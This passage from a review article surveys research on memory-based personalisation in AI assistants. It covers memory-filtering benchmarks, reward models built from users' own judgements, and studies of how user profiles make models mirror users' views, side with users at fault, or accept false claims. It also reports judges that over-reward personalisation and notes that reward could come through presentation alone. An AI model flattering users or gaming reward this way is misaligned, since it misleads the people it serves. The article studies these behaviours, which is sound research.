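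| Method | Fully irrelevant | Baiting | Repetition | Average of all categories |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No processing | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 | 40.5 |
| Reminder | 66.2 | 49.4 | 60.9 | 52.9 |
| Few-Shot-CoT | 79.5 | 49.8 | 63.2 | 57.8 |
| Self-Critic | 41.7 | 33.8 | 56.1 | 43.2 |
| ComoRAG | 43.2 | 38.0 | 57.3 | 43.6 |
| MARAG | 70.9 | 45.2 | 61.1 | 53.4 |

The methods that helped most can leave the model with no memories. MARAG's instructions, for example, allow it to report that nothing is relevant, while ComoRAG's ask for up to five key findings and do not mention that there may be none. This probably explains why the two methods had such different results even though both condense memories. Baiting questions remained difficult even for the best filters, which again suggests that superficial similarity is the harder problem.

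The largest improvement across the four memory systems was 20 points, for Few-Shot-CoT with Mem0. Reminder, Few-Shot-CoT and MARAG often reduced recall on LoCoMo, by as much as 8.5 points. Self-Critic and ComoRAG left recall roughly unchanged but improved the OP-Bench average by at most 6.7 points. LoCoMo mostly tests recall of facts from earlier conversations, so the recall figures don't show how much worse an assistant's recommendations became.

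The benefit also depended on the memory system. With RAG, Few-Shot-CoT raised the average by only 1.5 points and lowered the scores for irrelevant and baiting questions. Developers would therefore have to test a filter with the memory system they plan to use.

### Learning from users' own judgements

The benchmarks so far rely on researchers, annotators or language models to decide when a memory belongs in a reply. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead asked the users themselves. Participants used their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile and a list of recent questions, and added events from the past month. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then answered each question twice, once with nine retrieved memories and once with none. The final data contained 821 judgements from 87 people.

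The researchers also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to use the memories:

| Instructions | Preferred the reply with memory | Preferred the reply without memory | About the same |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

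Users liked replies with memory less as the instructions encouraged more personalisation. Even with the most cautious instructions, they only slightly preferred replies with memory, and the difference could be due to chance. With the middle set of instructions, users more often preferred replies with memory from GPT-5.2 and Claude, but preferred Gemini's replies without memory by 59.5% to 30.7%.

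For each participant, the researchers chose the 15 questions out of about 100 where memory changed the answer most. Memory may be able to do the most good or harm on those 15, so this result does not mean that memory is useless for most questions.

Automatic judges chose personalised replies much more often than users did. On the 291 pairs where users had a clear preference, users chose the reply with memory 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2 as a judge chose it 67.2% of the time, and Skywork, a model trained to predict human preferences, chose it 81.1% of the time. A developer who used either judge to improve an assistant could therefore make it over-personalise, much as persona F1 and C-Score can lead an agent to overuse its persona.

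The researchers built a reward model, a program that predicts which reply a person will prefer, to correct this bias. A language model first studied examples of people's choices and proposed criteria that might explain them. In one run this produced 12 features, three of them about the use of memory. The reward model then learned a weight for each:

p = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂)

Here p is the probability that the user prefers the reply with memory, each x is a standardised feature score, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. As before, σ gives a value between 0 and 1. If b is 0 and every feature is average, p is 50%. If the memories are then one standard deviation more relevant to the question than average, the sum rises by 0.386 and p rises to about 60%. If instead the reply with memory has one standard deviation more headings relative to the other reply, the sum rises by 0.646 and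 p rises to about 66%. Unwarranted assumptions about the user lower p.

The reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences of people whose judgements it had not seen. The GPT-5.2 judge predicted 58.1%, or 59.6% when given the same criteria, and always choosing the reply without memory would have been right 55.0% of the time. The reward model's improvement over that rule was smaller for Gemini's replies, because the rule was already right 70.6% of the time and the reward model 75.0%.

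The model can probably still be improved. When ten participants repeated some of their judgements after three days, they chose the same reply in 73.9% of the cases where they had first had a strong preference. The researchers treat this as a figure their model is approaching, but it reflects variation in both of a person's answers. If people choose the reply they usually favour about 85% of the time, two of their answers will agree about 74% of the time, and a model that always predicted their usual choice would be right about 85% of the time.

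The researchers have not yet used the reward model to train an assistant, so its effect on useful personalisation is unknown. Such training might reduce unwarranted assumptions, but it could also make replies longer and full of headings. A version of the reward model without the three memory features still predicted 67.0% of the preferences, compared with 62.5% for a version with only those three. An assistant trained on the full model could therefore earn much of its reward through presentation, without getting better at deciding which memories to use.

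## Does a user profile make an assistant agree too readily or offer fewer options?

When Gemini plans a trip to Australia around coffee shops, the user also misses out on everything the plan leaves out. A profile can narrow advice in this way, and it can also make an assistant agree too readily. Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for several kinds of agreement, which a profile affects differently:

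- accepting a false statement, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from space
- siding with a user who is at fault in a quarrel
- mirroring the user's views, for example by criticising a philosopher because the user dislikes that school of thought
- warmth, such as telling an upset user that their feelings make sense

Warmth is not a fault in itself, because an assistant can be kind and still disagree.

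### Measuring the options left out

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed PRISK, a test with 3,000 cases. They gave 13 models the same questions with no information about the user, with a profile, with memories retrieved from past conversations, and with both. Each profile lists ten attributes, including age, gender, health, emotional state and a stated preference. Some profiles come from Reddit posts and others are synthetic. Language models wrote the past conversations, which cover subjects similar to the questions but don't contain the answers.

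To measure narrowing, the researchers combined 50 user profiles with 100 requests for advice, such as how to earn extra income. They pooled all the options that the models suggested to any of the 50 users, about 20 per question. A language model then marked which options would be useful to each user. If V is the pool, A the options useful to this user, C the options in the reply and C₀ those in a reply without personalisation, then:

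coverage = |C| / |V|

useful-item recall = |C ∩ A| / |A|

relative coverage = |C| / |C₀|

Suppose the pool contains 20 ways to earn extra income, and 12 of them would suit a nurse with a chronic illness. The ordinary reply lists ten, and the personalised reply lists six, five of which would suit her. The personalised reply's coverage is 6/20 (0.30), its useful-item recall is 5/12 (0.42), and its relative coverage is 6/10 (0.60).

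A fourth measure, the attribute exclusion rate, checks whether an omission is linked to a particular attribute:

exclusion rate = share of users with the attribute who miss a useful option − share of other users who miss it

If consulting would suit every user, but the model leaves it out for eight of ten users in poor health and three of ten healthy users, the rate is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the model never suggested consulting to anyone, the rate would be 1 − 1 = 0.

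The table gives average useful-item recall for the 13 models, along with human ratings of how useful the replies were:

| Information about the user | Useful-item recall | Usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 81.3% | 4.6 |
| Retrieved memories | 55.0% | 4.4 |
| Profile | 43.5% | 4.5 |
| Both | 39.6% | 4.3 |

The paper reports an average degradation of 41.7% for narrowing. This is a fall of 41.7 percentage points, from 81.3 to 39.6. Relative to the starting level, models lost about half of the useful options.

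Recall favours long lists, since a reply that recommends the best three of 12 useful options scores 0.25, while one that lists all 12 scores 1. This may be why the usefulness ratings fell so little, although raters may also not have known which options a reply left out.

Omissions that follow stereotypes are more worrying than short lists. On the question about extra income, models steered users aged 22 or under towards online surveys and small digital tasks, and women towards selling crafts. They were less likely to suggest consulting to users in poor health. But this analysis covers only one question, with 42 possible answers. At the 5% significance level, one or two of the 42 could appear linked to any given attribute by chance.

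The size of the narrowing effect is also uncertain. With both a profile and memories, Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled 30.6% of useful options in the main results, but 62.5% in a separate check of how many memories to retrieve, in what appears to be the same condition. The direction of the effect is more dependable, because recall fell for all 13 models.

Wang and colleagues then had five models consider, before replying, whether they needed the profile and memories. This greatly reduced irrelevant mentions of the user in some models, but raised recall of useful items by only 5.5 to 14.2 points. A reply may leave out the user's age and still offer only jobs that the model associates with young people.

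### Mirroring the user's views

PRISK also reports sycophancy scores, on a scale where 100 means no sycophancy. The average was 86.9 without user information, 67.3 with memories, 30.9 with a profile and 25.3 with both. PRISK gives the drop with both as an average degradation of 61.7%, but this figure is again in percentage points. The relative drop is about 71%.

These figures appear to measure only how much models mirror users' views. PRISK separately tests whether models side with users who are at fault, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 67.5% of the time without a profile. The model's score of 99.8 on the main scale therefore cannot include those cases.

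The judge, GPT-5.1, compares each reply with one written without personalisation. It gives the lowest score, 0, if the reply is heavily skewed towards the user's preference or explicitly mentions that preference. A balanced reply could therefore score 0 because it acknowledged the user's preference.

Some examples are clear cases of mirroring. A user who favours pragmatism and finds German Idealism deliberately obscure asked GPT-5.4 to assess Hegel. The model wrote that "from your stated preference" the main point was that Hegel often turns insight into fog, and it concluded that his reputation was inflated. Another example is less convincing. Gemini 2.5 Pro called the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's influence significant but contentious and often indirect, a description that could also appear in a neutral encyclopedia. The judge treated this as mirroring because the user disliked Feyerabend's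 views.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the user's stated preference affects the reply. When the researchers reversed that preference, 94.8% of the replies shifted in the opposite direction.

Real conversations reveal a user's opinions less plainly. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use GPT-4.1 mini for everyday tasks for two weeks. The students averaged 90 queries each. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then explained possible government policies on ten topics, such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's conversations in the input. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation matched their own politics.

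Adding the conversations made no significant difference on average. Mirroring increased only when the model could infer the student's politics accurately. For each point on a five-point scale of accuracy, the rating rose by 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 mini. PRISK shows how models respond when a profile states an opinion on the subject of the question, whereas the students' conversations often contained little about politics.

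### Siding with a user who is at fault

Jain and colleagues also tested replies to ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one, a traveller takes a free hotel room during a 17-hour delay and leaves a friend, who has no visa, in a noisy airport. Reddit users had judged all ten posters to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the poster was in the wrong.

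The next table shows how often that happened without any context, and the change in percentage points after the researchers added either the student's conversations or a memory profile summarising them:

| Model | No context | Conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
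| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |

The memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, but the raw conversations did not. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user, but they did not test the instruction on its own.

A larger study, *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026), found no such effect. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models 250 conflicts from the same forum, with and without a randomly chosen user profile describing demographics, intelligence and Big Five traits. GPT-4o mini then judged which reply in each pair held the user more responsible. It chose the personalised reply 50.3% of the time, and none of the nine models showed a significant difference.

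The personalised replies were warmer but no more lenient. The judge found them more emotionally validating in 63.8% of pairs and less directive in 68.3%.

On 250 general requests for personal advice, the profile again made replies warmer, but it also made them question the user's framing more often. The judge picked the personalised reply as more accepting of the framing in only 26.8% of pairs. Kelley and Riedl see this as a sign of independence. But if a model answers a question about regretting purchases by diagnosing the user's personality, it could also be over-personalising.

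In debates, a profile made models sound more open when users disagreed with them. However, a profile alone did not significantly increase how often Qwen3 235B changed sides over ten rounds of argument. The model changed sides more often when its opponent argued from personal experience, but the arguments themselves were also different in those debates.

### Accepting false or doubtful claims

Agreement is only a fault if the user's claim deserves a challenge. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore measured "inappropriate agreement", defined as validating a claim that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 synthetic users from PersonaMem-v2 and labelled each claim in advance, for example as false or contested. A language model then used these labels to grade the replies, and its grades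 matched human judgments about 92% of the time.

They tested 14 models with different material before the message. The long conversations had about 32,000 tokens. The table gives the change in inappropriate agreement from a baseline of about 22%:

| Material before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| The user's profile | +6.97 |
| A very different user's profile | +0.35 (not significant) |
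| A long technical conversation | −1.45 |
| The user's profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| The user's own long conversation | +1.70 |
| The user's profile, then their own long conversation | +3.53 |

The user's profile raised inappropriate agreement most when it came just before the message. In that position, it raised agreement for all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Adding the profile raised agreement by 3.87 points after the technical conversation and by 1.82 points after the user's own conversation, perhaps because the user's conversation already contained much of the same information.

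These effects are probably larger than they would be in ordinary use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote the messages to elicit agreement with a particular user, and synthetic users express their preferences more plainly than most people do.

Kelley and Riedl gave nine models 999 multiple-choice questions on philosophy and law from MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, and had the user claim to "strongly believe" a wrong answer. This claim lowered average accuracy in philosophy by 14 percentage points without a user profile and 15 with one, and in law by 15 and 16 points. Adding a profile did not significantly change how often eight of the models accepted the wrong answer in philosophy, or how often seven did in law. Mistral Small accepted the wrong answer less often in law with a profile (57.2%) than without one (67.8%).

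### Why do the results disagree?

Separating the outcomes resolves some of the disagreement. Kelley and Riedl used the same kind of profile throughout and found more warmth, no change in blame and almost no change in accuracy. A profile can therefore affect an assistant's tone without affecting its judgment. This does not explain why Bhattacharjee and colleagues found more inappropriate agreement.

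The factual nature of the questions does not explain it either, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues still found a rise of 5.15 percentage points, from 16.57%, on factual claims alone.

The best-supported explanation is how well the profile matches the question. Kelley and Riedl assigned profiles at random, and a profile describing someone as retired and introverted gives a model little reason to accept their mistake about Socrates. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message for a particular user. When they swapped in another user's profile, the effect almost vanished, as it did in the MMLU-Pro test. Repeating the MMLU-Pro test with matching profiles would check this explanation directly, but nobody appears to have done so.

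The profile's position also matters, since its effect shrank when a long conversation followed it. But position can't explain the MMLU-Pro result, because those prompts were short and the profile was always close to the question.

The answer format may also have contributed, though none of these studies tested this. Models had to answer the MMLU-Pro questions with a single letter, so they had to either accept or reject the user's wrong answer. In a written reply, a model can also fail to correct the user by avoiding the subject, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues may count as inappropriate agreement. The MMLU-Pro user stated the wrong answer forcefully, which may have limited how much pressure a profile could add.

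Small samples are only a partial explanation. With about 500 questions per subject, a test of a single model could easily miss a five-point rise in how often the model accepts wrong answers. But the average loss of accuracy across the nine models grew by only one point, so any general effect was probably small.

The match between profile and question explains the results on personal conflicts less well. The students' memory profiles were not written for those conflicts, yet they made three models much more likely to side with the user. Wang and colleagues also found that a profile made Gemini 2.5 Flash side with users at fault 19.5% more often, while Kelley and Riedl found no significant change in how the same model assigned blame. Differences between models therefore can't fully explain the mixed results.

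Differences in the profiles or instructions are more likely explanations. PRISK's profiles include the user's emotional state, which might make a model reluctant to criticise. Kelley and Riedl gave no instructions on how to use the profile, whereas Jain and colleagues told the models to personalise. Instructions strongly affect how often assistants apply unsuitable preferences, so they could also affect sycophancy. Testing this would require giving the same models the same profiles and conflicts, with and without the instruction to personalise.

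The effect of long conversations also varies. Unrelated technical material slightly reduced inappropriate agreement in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests. But in Jain and colleagues' study, unrelated synthetic conversations increased how often models sided with users, by 5 points for GPT-4.1 mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. The Llama figure is the least reliable, because the researchers discarded the 55% of its synthetic conversations that caused nonsensical replies.

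Step-by-step reasoning might also change the results. Bhattacharjee and colleagues turned it off for all 14 models, so their figures may not apply to assistants that reason before they reply.
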